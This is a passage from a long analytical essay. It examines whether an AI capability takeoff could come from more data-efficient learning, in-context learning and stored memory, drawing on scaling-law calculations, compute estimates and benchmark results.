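The factor in brackets is 1.32 with the corrected constants and 0.93 with the 2022 constants. With the corrected constants, the total remaining gain is therefore about three quarters of the gain from the last tenfold increase. With the 2022 constants, it is slightly larger than the gain from that increase.

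A learner on the same curve can't gain more than this from the same text, however efficient it is. With the corrected constants, a learner 100 times more data-efficient would gain about four fifths of the 0.032. A learner 50,000 times more efficient, which is near the low end of the raw comparison with people, would gain almost all of it. An ordinary model would gain about two thirds of it just by training on all 300 trillion tokens.

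An experiment with ordinary models suggests that such a gain would be useful but far short of a takeoff. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with 3 billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens. One was trained on 50 billion distinct tokens repeated 20 times, and the other had 482 billion distinct tokens. The model with more distinct text had an error 0.027 lower on unseen web pages and answered 1.7 percentage points more questions correctly across six benchmarks.

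The formula may not hold at 15 trillion tokens, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs of at most 500 billion, 30 times fewer. Other experiments imply slower progress. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.23 to 0.24. If that curve held up to 15 trillion tokens, the remaining error would be about 0.13, four times as much as under the corrected constants. But that curve comes from runs of at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens, nearly 10,000 times fewer than 15 trillion.

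E, the error that supposedly no model can remove, is a bigger problem. Its standard error in the corrected fit is 0.03, about as large as the total gain still available from text under the formula. E is also only the level at which the fitted curve for one family of models flattens out, not a direct measurement of how unpredictable writing is. A new kind of learner might notice patterns that transformers would miss however much they read, and its curve would then flatten out at a lower level. We can't determine from the formula whether that lower level exists.

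Average error can also hide large differences in skill. Suppose one token in every thousand is a hard one, such as the step that makes a proof work or the diagnosis at the end of a case report. If a current model gives the right token a probability of 1% and a better learner gives it 90%, the average error falls by only

$$\frac{4.61-0.11}{1{,}000}\approx 0.0045$$

The better learner could make seven such leaps in every thousand tokens and still stay within the 0.032. Similarly, language models already predict the next token better than people do, so whatever people learn better than models do must barely affect this average.

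A jump from existing text therefore requires either a lower floor or hidden skills of this kind. Both are possible, but neither follows from the fact that people need fewer words to learn.

### What it would cost to read like a person

Sutskever suggested that a learner as data-efficient as a person might need too much computation to run at full scale. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. His estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ranged from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

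A person reading 250 words a minute takes in about 5.5 tokens a second. For 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{5.5\ \text{tokens per second}}\approx 2.7\times10^{12}\ \text{seconds}\approx 86{,}000\ \text{years}$$

At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the reading would take about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations. That is about 70 times the roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta used to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and is among the largest models whose developers have published how much computation their training took.

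| Operations per second for a brain | Operations to read 15 trillion tokens | Compared with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | about 70 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | about 7,000 times |

The middle figure is large but not out of reach. It is 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per token, about the same as training an ordinary model with 30 trillion weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that computation for pretraining has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 70-fold increase takes about three years. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, which is 18 times what this reader would need.

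But the estimate allows no time to stop and think. At Greenblatt's slower pace of one token a second, the compute needed would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the top of Carlsmith's range, even the run that Epoch AI projected for 2028 would have too little compute, so Sutskever's worry would be justified.

A developer could avoid the 86,000-year wait by having 86,000 readers work at once for a year. Each would read about 170 million tokens, slightly less than a person hears and reads before adulthood. Each would therefore have seen almost none of the library. To get one learner with all of their knowledge, the developer would have to merge what they had learned.

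In ordinary training, thousands of chips process different pieces of text using the same weights. After each step, the software combines their adjustments and gives every chip the same new weights, so the copies never drift apart. This suits a method that learns by many small adjustments better than it suits a human-like student, who uses each chapter to understand the next. Copies that studied separately for a year would each organise their knowledge differently, and averaging their weights would probably ruin it.

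The readers could instead teach a single student. In a small example from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, eight models generated text together, and a new model the same size as one of them learned from it. The new model kept 83% of the group's advantage over a single model. But all eight were trained on the same text, so their knowledge overlapped heavily. Merging the knowledge of thousands of specialists would be much harder. Faster chips would help by reducing the number of readers needed. At 100 times human speed, about 860 readers could finish in a year.

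### Experiments that get more from the same text

Researchers have found several ways to learn more from a fixed amount of text. Most of them pay for it with computation.

The simplest way to gain more from existing text is to reread it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that reading the same text four times is nearly as good as reading fresh text each time. It estimated that rereading could at most match having 3 to 15 times as much text. Each pass takes as much computation as the one before.

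Rereading can also make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, researchers trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, and performance fell after too many passes. Making the models larger eventually hurt too, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The likely cause was memorisation, and the researchers fixed it by penalising large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual. After that, larger models did better across all the sizes they tried. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Their best group of five models matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers extended the trend to infinitely many, infinitely large models and estimated that the limit would be equivalent to 5.17 times as much text.

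This took far more computation than is usual for so little text. Each of the five models had 1.4 billion weights and probably made about 16 passes over the text. Together they used roughly 11,000 times the computation of a single pass by a model of the usual size for 200 million tokens.

The experiment's results also don't suggest the steeper curve that Hoffmann and colleagues hoped for, though the researchers call their fits noisy. When they repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, all three of their recipes improved with text at nearly the same rate, so the best recipe acted like a fixed multiplier on the amount of text. If a fivefold multiplier carried over to 15 trillion tokens, the corrected scaling law implies that the remaining error would fall from 0.032 to about 0.017.

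Narrower material gave a larger gain. The same researchers further trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematical text. Eight copies, trained separately on 4 billion tokens and then averaged, scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of it came from better training settings. Smaller batches and several passes raised the score of a single copy trained on the same 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the 73-billion-token run used neither.

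A model can also write new text based on existing text. Yang and colleagues searched their training text for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They trained a model to write one document in each pair when given the other, then had it write companions for documents throughout the collection. For example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines from a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego. The model produced 75 billion new tokens from 10 billion tokens of real text.

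A fresh model trained on the mixture started out worse than one that only reread the real text, but it kept improving after the other had levelled off. Its final accuracy gain was 42% of what a third model gained from 20 times as much real text. In a larger test with 50 billion real tokens, the figure was 48%, although the comparison model had only about ten times as much distinct text. Ordinary training evidently doesn't use some of the connections between documents.

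This method uses computation too. Yang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, but training and running the model that generated the documents took extra computation. The method also adds errors: an automated check found factual mistakes in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller test and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) took 200 million tokens of web text and used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite each document up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites to the training text helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and more rewrites seemed unlikely to help much. Joining all versions of a document into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. Putting the original last worked best, perhaps because a model learns more from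 reconstructing a detailed document from vaguer versions than from summarising it.

Kim and colleagues got the largest gain, 1.80 times, by cutting each document into pieces and adding, at every cut, reasoning written by Llama that leads from the text before it to the text after it. All of these gains came on top of those from averaging several models, so developers could combine the methods. But generating and training on so much extra text takes computation. Llama had also learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so some of the benefit may come from passing its knowledge on to the student models. The researchers argue that this can't be the whole explanation, partly because more capable students benefited more.

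One method did save computation. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on moving patterns before showing them any language. The patterns came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that keep changing according to their neighbours, in this case by rules that small neural networks supplied. After 164 million tokens of these patterns, models with 400 million to 3 billion weights learned language up to 1.6 times faster and ended up predicting it up to 6% better. The patterns also worked better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text used in the same way.

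Since the patterns contain no words or facts, they must teach something more general, probably how to work out a rule from examples and keep applying it. Models normally learn this from language. If they can learn it first from artificial data that is easy to generate, then they now use some of their training text to learn a skill that doesn't require text.

For general text, the multipliers in these experiments run from about 1.5 to 5, but the experiments used tens of thousands of times less text than the leading models use. AI companies may have better unpublished methods. Still, the public results look like the series of partial improvements that Christiano and Greenblatt expect, and none comes close to the 50,000-fold gap with people.

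### What nobody wrote down

Existing text also has gaps that no reading method alone can fill. A chemistry paper gives the temperature and solvent, but it may leave out how the mixture looks just before it goes wrong, because the chemist learned that by watching and never put it into words. It probably also leaves out failed attempts. No paper contains measurements of a compound that nobody has made.

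A learner can work out part of what writers leave out by thinking. Someone who understands chemistry well can often work out why a procedure has an apparently pointless step, and what would happen without it. Llama did a crude version of this in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when it guessed at the reasoning that the original writers had left out. Training on these guesses helped more than training on any number of rewrites.

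*Pre-training under infinite compute* found that a model trained on both the original text and text generated by an earlier model of the same size clearly beat the earlier model. So the breakdown that Byrnes expected from endless training on a model's own output isn't inevitable, at least for a single round with real text mixed in. But the paper also found that this technique adds nothing when developers are already averaging several models. It looks more like a way to get the same benefit with fewer resources than the start of a process that could go on indefinitely.

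A learner can also generate its own failed attempts, as AlphaZero did, wherever it can tell that they failed. It then needs human writing only to get started, so it can learn an almost arbitrarily large amount per word of that writing, though it needs more computation to do so.

Facts about the world are harder to learn from existing text. A learner might predict a new compound's melting point from known ones, but if the existing measurements fit two theories equally well, somebody has to make the compound and measure it. The same goes for a drug's rare side effects or what a company's customers will pay for. A better learner would choose its experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for the results. So if a jump did come from existing text, it would come first in fields such as mathematics, where the answers follow from what people have already written.

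## What models can and cannot learn in context

In scenario B, the size of any jump in capability depends on how much a model can learn within a session, because a lasting memory can keep only what the model has learned.

### How a fixed network learns from its input

A trained network applies the same weights to every input, but its activations depend on everything it has processed so far. In-context learning happens entirely in those activations.

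Suppose the input pairs Uruguay with Montevideo and Brazil with Brasilia, then gives Belarus with a blank for the model to fill. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to later ones. To do this, the layer computes three shorter lists for every token. The query encodes what information would be useful at this point, the key encodes what kind of information the token carries, and the value encodes the information itself.

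The layer compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of each token so far. The better the match with token *i*, the larger that token's share of the attention:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the shares add up to 1. The layer multiplies each token's value by its share and adds the total to the current token's activations.

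An early layer can use this to mark "Montevideo" as the word that followed "Uruguay". At the end of the input, a later layer can look up the words that followed the other countries, all of which were capital cities. Each layer also contains an ordinary network that applies knowledge from the weights, such as that Minsk is the capital of Belarus.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) builds on earlier findings that examples of a task shift the activations at the end of the input in nearly the same direction, whatever the question. Adding this shift, known as a task vector, to the activations of a model given no examples reproduces much of the benefit of having them. In such cases, the examples identify the task, and the model answers using what it learned in pretraining.

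### Two theories of in-context learning

According to the Bayesian theory of in-context learning, a model infers which task it faces from among those it learned in pretraining. Each example in the prompt makes some of these tasks more likely.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this in small transformers that they trained from scratch. In one experiment, the model saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next colour. To see what is at stake, imagine a model that has trained on only two urns, one with 30% red balls and one with 60%. It now meets a new urn with 90%, and nine of the first ten balls are red. If the model has memorised its training urns, it will conclude that this is almost certainly the 60% urn. It will give the next ball a 60% chance of being red, and no number of further draws will raise that figure.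 A model that has learned to count, and starts with no preference between red and other colours, will estimate

$$\frac{\text{red balls seen}+1}{\text{balls seen}+2}=\frac{10}{12}\approx 83\%$$

and will get closer to 90% as it sees more balls.

The transformers memorised the training tasks when there were few of them and learned the general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later lost it, because memorised answers fit the training tasks better. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A long list of tasks is more complex than a single rule that covers them all, so a network takes longer to learn the list.

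On this theory, a model whose pretraining was varied enough can handle a new task, but only if the task belongs to a family it has learned to deal with. Learning to count balls, for example, doesn't prepare it to fit a curve. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, cite three studies in which models had only a limited ability to extend in-context learning beyond their training tasks. Their own mathematical analysis suggests that including more rare and extreme tasks in pretraining helps a model recognise the right task when conditions change, but also means it needs more training data to generalise well.

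The gradient-descent theory holds that the network runs a learning procedure as it reads. Gradient descent is the method of small, repeated weight adjustments that developers use in training. As Dherin and colleagues showed, text in the input affects the output in the same way as a small temporary change to the weights. In one simplified case, they also proved that this change is exactly one step of gradient descent. The network predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by a number ω, and reading the examples has the same effect as replacing ω₀ with

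$$\omega_1=\omega_0-\eta\sum_i(\omega_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose ω₀ is 0, η is 0.1, and the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Then ω₁ is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The right answer is 2, so the network has gone halfway to learning the rule. More layers could take more steps.

A network that learned this way wouldn't need earlier training on the rule, so under this theory it could learn more kinds of new tasks. But its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take before it produces a token. The proof also covers only a very simple network with specially chosen weights. For ordinary models, Dherin and colleagues point out that anyone can rewrite any series of weight changes as gradient descent on some measure of error, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of how those models learn.

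The theories are compatible, since a model trained on enough line-fitting problems might learn gradient descent because it is a good way to infer the line. Whether in-context learning could produce a takeoff depends on how wide a range of problems a model's learned procedures cover, and finding that out takes experiments.

### The same material in context and in training

Several experiments compare in-context learning with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small body of new material.

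Models reason better from a few facts when the facts are in context than when they are fine-tuned on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sets of invented facts, either as input or as training data. One set described fictional celebrities, with the name before the description. After fine-tuning, the model almost never picked the right name when it saw the description first, because it preferred names that had appeared as answers in training. With the whole set in context, it almost always picked the right name.

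The results were similar, though less extreme, for comparisons between made-up creatures and for simple logical deductions. The researchers also built a larger world of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced its words with nonsense and described it in 2,200 short articles. On reversed facts and deductions, models again did better with the articles in context than after fine-tuning on them. Context helped very little with the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the articles stated only the larger group they belonged to.

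Fine-tuning caught up with in-context learning when the researchers had a model read the material in context and write down what followed from it, then added these inferences to the training data. On some tests, fine-tuning then did better. So the weights could hold the knowledge in a flexible form, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't include the reasoning needed to put it there.

Training works better than in-context learning when a model has to learn a hidden pattern from a large set of examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial grammars to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. The models saw up to 1,024 strings of symbols and then had to give higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually did better on the language used for training.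 On other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only for languages close to the original.

Larger models learned better in context, but model size made little difference to fine-tuning. In-context learning also depended on the symbols used to write the language. A model that had fully learned the grammar would perform equally well with any symbols, so these models probably relied partly on associations from pretraining.

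The amount of material also matters. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested Google's open Gemma-2 models on 23 tasks that were hard for language models in 2022, such as naming a shape from the commands that draw it. They also tried a combined method, fine-tuning the model on inputs that contained worked examples and supplying examples again during the test. The table shows average accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

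| Model and number of examples | Context only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, 30 examples | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 billion weights, about 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| 27 billion weights, 30 examples | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| 27 billion weights, about 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, in-context learning was more accurate than fine-tuning, but it didn't improve with the other 120. The researchers tried several numbers of examples in context and reported the best result, so overfilling the context doesn't explain why it didn't improve. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did improve a little in context, from 72.8% to 76.6%. The combined method was the most accurate throughout and needed three to ten times fewer examples to reach the same accuracy, so each kind of learning evidently contributes something the other doesn't.

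In a paper mainly about getting one AI model to edit another's weights, Skianis and Likas found a similar pattern on much easier tasks. A model with 494 million weights averaged 42.4% accuracy with one example in context and 85.1% with eight. The table compares larger and smaller sets of examples with three kinds of training.

| Number of examples | In context | Training all weights | Training a small add-on (LoRA) | Training one very small change |
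|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.3% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 88.6% |

In-context accuracy levelled off at 16 examples. Two of the three training methods kept improving, but at 32 examples the best was less than one percentage point more accurate than in-context learning. The third also levelled off. The six tasks were finding opposites, capitals, past tenses and French translations, doubling a number, and adding seven. The model could already do most of this, so the examples mainly showed what sort of answer to give, and the model had little more to learn from them.

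Which method did better also depended on the task. With 16 examples, the model doubled numbers correctly 80.6% of the time in context and 99.8% of the time after training all its weights. When adding seven, it was correct 83.9% of the time in context and 67.4% after training. In-context learning was also much less sensitive to phrasing. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the tasks as questions and answers, in-context accuracy stayed at about 89%, while the accuracy of models trained on the original phrasing fell to between 48% and 62%.

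All the models in these comparisons except Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 27 billion weights or fewer, and today's best models may make better use of long lists of examples. But if the pattern holds for them, putting a large body of text into a model's context can't replace training on it. Scenario B would then work best for short material with many implications, such as a manual or a proof.

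### A grammar book and other documents

Learning a language from a book is a harder test that people can also take. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. For *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models material from a Kalamang grammar, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. On a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, the best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. A year later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

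Aycock and colleagues found a simpler explanation for that result than a model learning a language in minutes. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), they report that almost all the benefit came from the book's example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. They got comparable results by fine-tuning an ordinary translation model on the examples.

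*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn from a wider range of documents. Experts wrote or adapted 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, including the laws of a fictional country, invented programming languages and tables of experimental data. They set 1,899 tasks based on this material. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

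Given the documents, ten leading models from late 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% overall and over 40% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying legal rules. The models did worst on tasks that required them to discover a pattern from data or a simulation, solving about 12% of them.

The models clearly learned much more than these results suggest, because each task has an average of 16.6 requirements and an answer that misses one counts as a failure. If a model met each requirement independently with the same probability, it would have to meet about 92% of them to solve 23.7% of the tasks. The true share is probably lower, because mistakes tend to occur together.

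Across all models, well over half of the failures involved overlooking something in the documents, and about as many involved misapplying something in them. In one task, an operator of delivery drones asked for an urgent flight and demanded a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly noticed that the manual contained no such command, but its program left out the request for airspace clearance, which the manual described as compulsory.

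*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements to information available in the task or the documents, most of them to explicit statements. The same paper tested 12 existing methods for helping models use their context and found only limited gains over supplying all the material. Making GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Newer models may do much better, as they have on a different test of learning within a session.

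### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar video games from ARC Prize, a foundation that develops tests of general reasoning. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, but people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games don't rely on cultural knowledge and that players have to carry what they learn from one level to the next.

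When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies.

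The gap between the two scores matters for scenario B. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the software handled what the model had seen and done. Software that chooses what to keep from earlier in a session can apparently raise a model's score from middling to nearly perfect.

The rise from 0.5% also weakens the claim that language models can't learn anything unfamiliar without training. But developers may have trained their models on similar games since March, in which case part of the improvement came from training. Each game is also fairly short, and figuring out how a game works is different from becoming one of the best players in the world.

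Sceptics illustrate this point with chess. A model could learn the rules from a page of text, but nobody expects it to reach grandmaster level in one session. People reach that level by playing and studying for years, until they can recognise good moves at a glance. If most valuable skills, such as fluency in a scientific theory that is still being developed, also require long practice, then in-context learning will teach models the rules of many subjects but won't enable them to master those subjects.

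The main obstacle is how much a model can learn from the examples in its context, rather than how many fit. A game of chess takes up roughly 300 tokens, so a window of a million tokens could hold more than 3,000 games, as many as a keen amateur might play in several years. But the experiments on grammars and hard tasks suggest that adding examples soon brings little benefit, and expert play consists of thousands of small patterns that nobody has managed to put into words. Byrnes made the same argument about understanding chemistry, but with chess anyone can measure the result.

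A model could get around the objection by writing a chess program during the session, as programmers have done for decades, and letting it choose the moves. That would work for games and some kinds of engineering, where a computer can search the options quickly, but it wouldn't help with judging a research idea.

The sceptics' claim is also a prediction, not an experimental result. Chess would be a poor test because models are trained on a great deal of writing about it. A better test would use a deep, newly invented game and let a model and a person practise it for the same number of games. If models caught up with the best human players without any change to their weights, the objection would fail.

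### What limits the length of the context

Even if in-context learning improved with more material, models would still need a context window large enough to hold it. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens can hold about half an hour of computer work, recorded from the screen at two frames a second. Ten million would hold about six hours, and ten billion would hold eight months of continuous recording. Text takes far fewer tokens, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that everything an office worker reads and thinks in a year might fit into about 35 million.

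A model needs much more memory than the text itself takes up, because it has to store the keys and values from every layer for later tokens to look up. The number of bytes per token is

$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{entries per head}\times\text{bytes per entry}$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and a head is one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, this comes to 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about 516,000 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the token itself. A million tokens would need 516 gigabytes, which is more than six AI chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold. Ten billion tokens would need about 65,000 such chips for a single user.

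Better designs greatly reduce the memory needed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the company's model needs only about 70,000 bytes per token because it stores the keys and values in compressed form. Ten billion tokens would then fit on fewer than 9,000 chips, which is still far too many for an office assistant.

The computation grows even faster than the memory. Standard attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so reading a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it was too expensive to run.

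Context windows would grow from one million tokens to ten billion in about 2.7 years at the 30-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, but they have barely grown since 2024. Growth could resume if someone finds a more efficient form of attention, but it would have to come mostly from better methods, because chip memory grows much more slowly than 30-fold a year.

Models also use long inputs less well than short ones. On CL-bench, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was over 20 percentage points lower on tasks with the longest inputs, labelled as over 120,000 tokens, than on those with inputs under 15,000. The size of the drop is uncertain because tasks with long documents may be harder for other reasons, and the paper elsewhere gives 65,000 tokens as the longest input. But Lampinen and colleagues had the same problem when they put their larger collections of facts in context.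 The documents interfered with each other, so the researchers used only an eighth of them at a time.

The effect also appears in longer work. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI notes that some models suddenly start making bad decisions and lose a lot of money well before their context windows are full. In ordinary conversations, models can fixate on their earlier mistakes, and users find it easier to start a new conversation.

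Even so, keeping everything in context is a strong baseline. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* uses 301 tasks, in sequences of related ones, to test whether AI systems improve with experience. Of the 12 systems tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning earned the highest average reward, 0.196. The same model earned 0.185 when working through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The difference is small, but the additional software didn't help the model learn from experience.

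### New abilities or old ones

People who expect little from scenario B often argue that examples only select among abilities the model already gained in training. The task-vector experiments support this view. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that also supports it. In some experiments, models classified text correctly even when researchers had randomly shuffled the labels in the examples, so the models must have recognised the kind of task and ignored how the examples paired texts with labels. But later work found that larger models could learn to use labels with no sensible connection to the text, and they could only have learned these from the context.

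Niu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published many intermediate versions from training. They used sequences of random tokens that were very unlikely to appear in any training text. The models could still find and continue the patterns, so they weren't just reproducing memorized text. But they did worse when the patterns consisted of rare tokens. A computer program that copies a sequence works equally well on any symbols, so the models hadn't learned a fully general procedure. On complex tasks, the ability developed gradually and predictably during training.

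Models can therefore learn new content in context, including rules that exist nowhere else. They do so with procedures acquired in training, which work best on familiar kinds of material. Dou and colleagues make the same distinction between the knowledge in their tests, which is new, and the reasoning, which the model already has.

This makes in-context learning more useful than the word "selection" suggests, because much work consists of applying familiar reasoning to new facts. It also means developers can improve in-context learning by training models on more varied tasks, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly performance can rise. But if mastering a subject requires new procedures as well as new facts, the model's weights will have to change too.

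## Whether what is learned in context can be kept

Scenario B requires a way to store what a model learns during a session. Software can save written notes, a small extra network can change as the model reads, or training can add the lessons to the model's main weights.

### Written notes

Most AI products with memory use notes. Chat assistants summarise past conversations in a user profile, and software adds the profile to the input of each new session. Programming tools do the same with a file of project instructions. Longer documents stay on disk until the model searches for them, a method called retrieval. Models also summarise their progress during long tasks. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a refinement called Context-Folding, in which the model opens a side branch for each subtask and keeps only a short summary of the result, so it needs about a tenth as much active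 context.

A note such as "Tarn lists start at 5" takes only a few tokens, people can read and correct it, and it still works after the developer replaces the model with a newer one. But writing good notes is hard, because the model has to work out what it now knows that a fresh copy wouldn't. Early chat assistants were bad at this, and they saved trivia and then brought it up in conversations where it was irrelevant.

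Supporters of "prosaic continual learning" think reinforcement learning could make models much better at writing and using notes. A model would finish a task and write notes about it. Fresh copies would then get the notes and attempt other tasks, mostly similar but some unrelated. The model's reward would be based on how well the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The model would learn to write down lessons that carry over to similar tasks, and the copies would learn from the unrelated tasks when to ignore a note.

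The supporters argue that the context window wouldn't fill up quickly. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model that can compress the old notes. This method is only a sketch and hasn't been tested. Its supporters accept that notes make a model better informed but not more intelligent, and say that gains in intelligence would still come from training the next model.

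### How much notes help

Snorkel AI's Continual Learning Bench, on which plain in-context learning did best, also measures how much a system gains from experience. Each system works through a series of related problems twice, once with its memory intact and once starting fresh on every problem. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieves:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{reward with memory}-\text{reward without}}{\text{maximum reward}-\text{reward without}}$$

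If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 0.15 divided by 0.60, or 25%.

In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more if it runs fewer. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars, which a system with memory needs to discover only once. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

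The table shows the average gain for eight of the 12 systems, with 95% confidence intervals where available, and the average cost of a run. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after every problem.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
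| Model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Even the best system missed about three quarters of the possible improvement. Systems often repeated early mistakes after feedback had exposed them. Keeping the full history worked clearly better than relying on the models' own notes, but it only tied with Mem0. The test also favours full histories, because each series has at most tens of problems and notes matter most when the history no longer fits in the context window.

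Notes can also make a model worse. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a model repaired code over 12 rounds and saved what it learned as reusable instructions. An instruction learned from one family of tasks could hurt performance on others. When the model used the same memory for every task, it did slightly worse than a model that never updated its memory. When it retrieved only the instructions from the matching family, it scored 0.063 higher than with the shared memory and 0.055 higher than with no updates. Typical scores were between 0.7 and 0.8.

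Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, found that results depend heavily on how related the tasks are. They built some series so that later tasks could reuse solutions or evidence from earlier ones, and compared them with series that had no such guarantee. In the looser series, memory often brought only limited gains and sometimes made performance worse. Real work probably resembles the looser series more, since people's tasks are not usually arranged so that each one builds on the last.

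Repeated rewriting is a further risk. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that a model writes from all its experience at once with notes that it keeps revising as new batches of experience arrive, and concludes that continuous updating makes useful memories faulty.

### Experience in research

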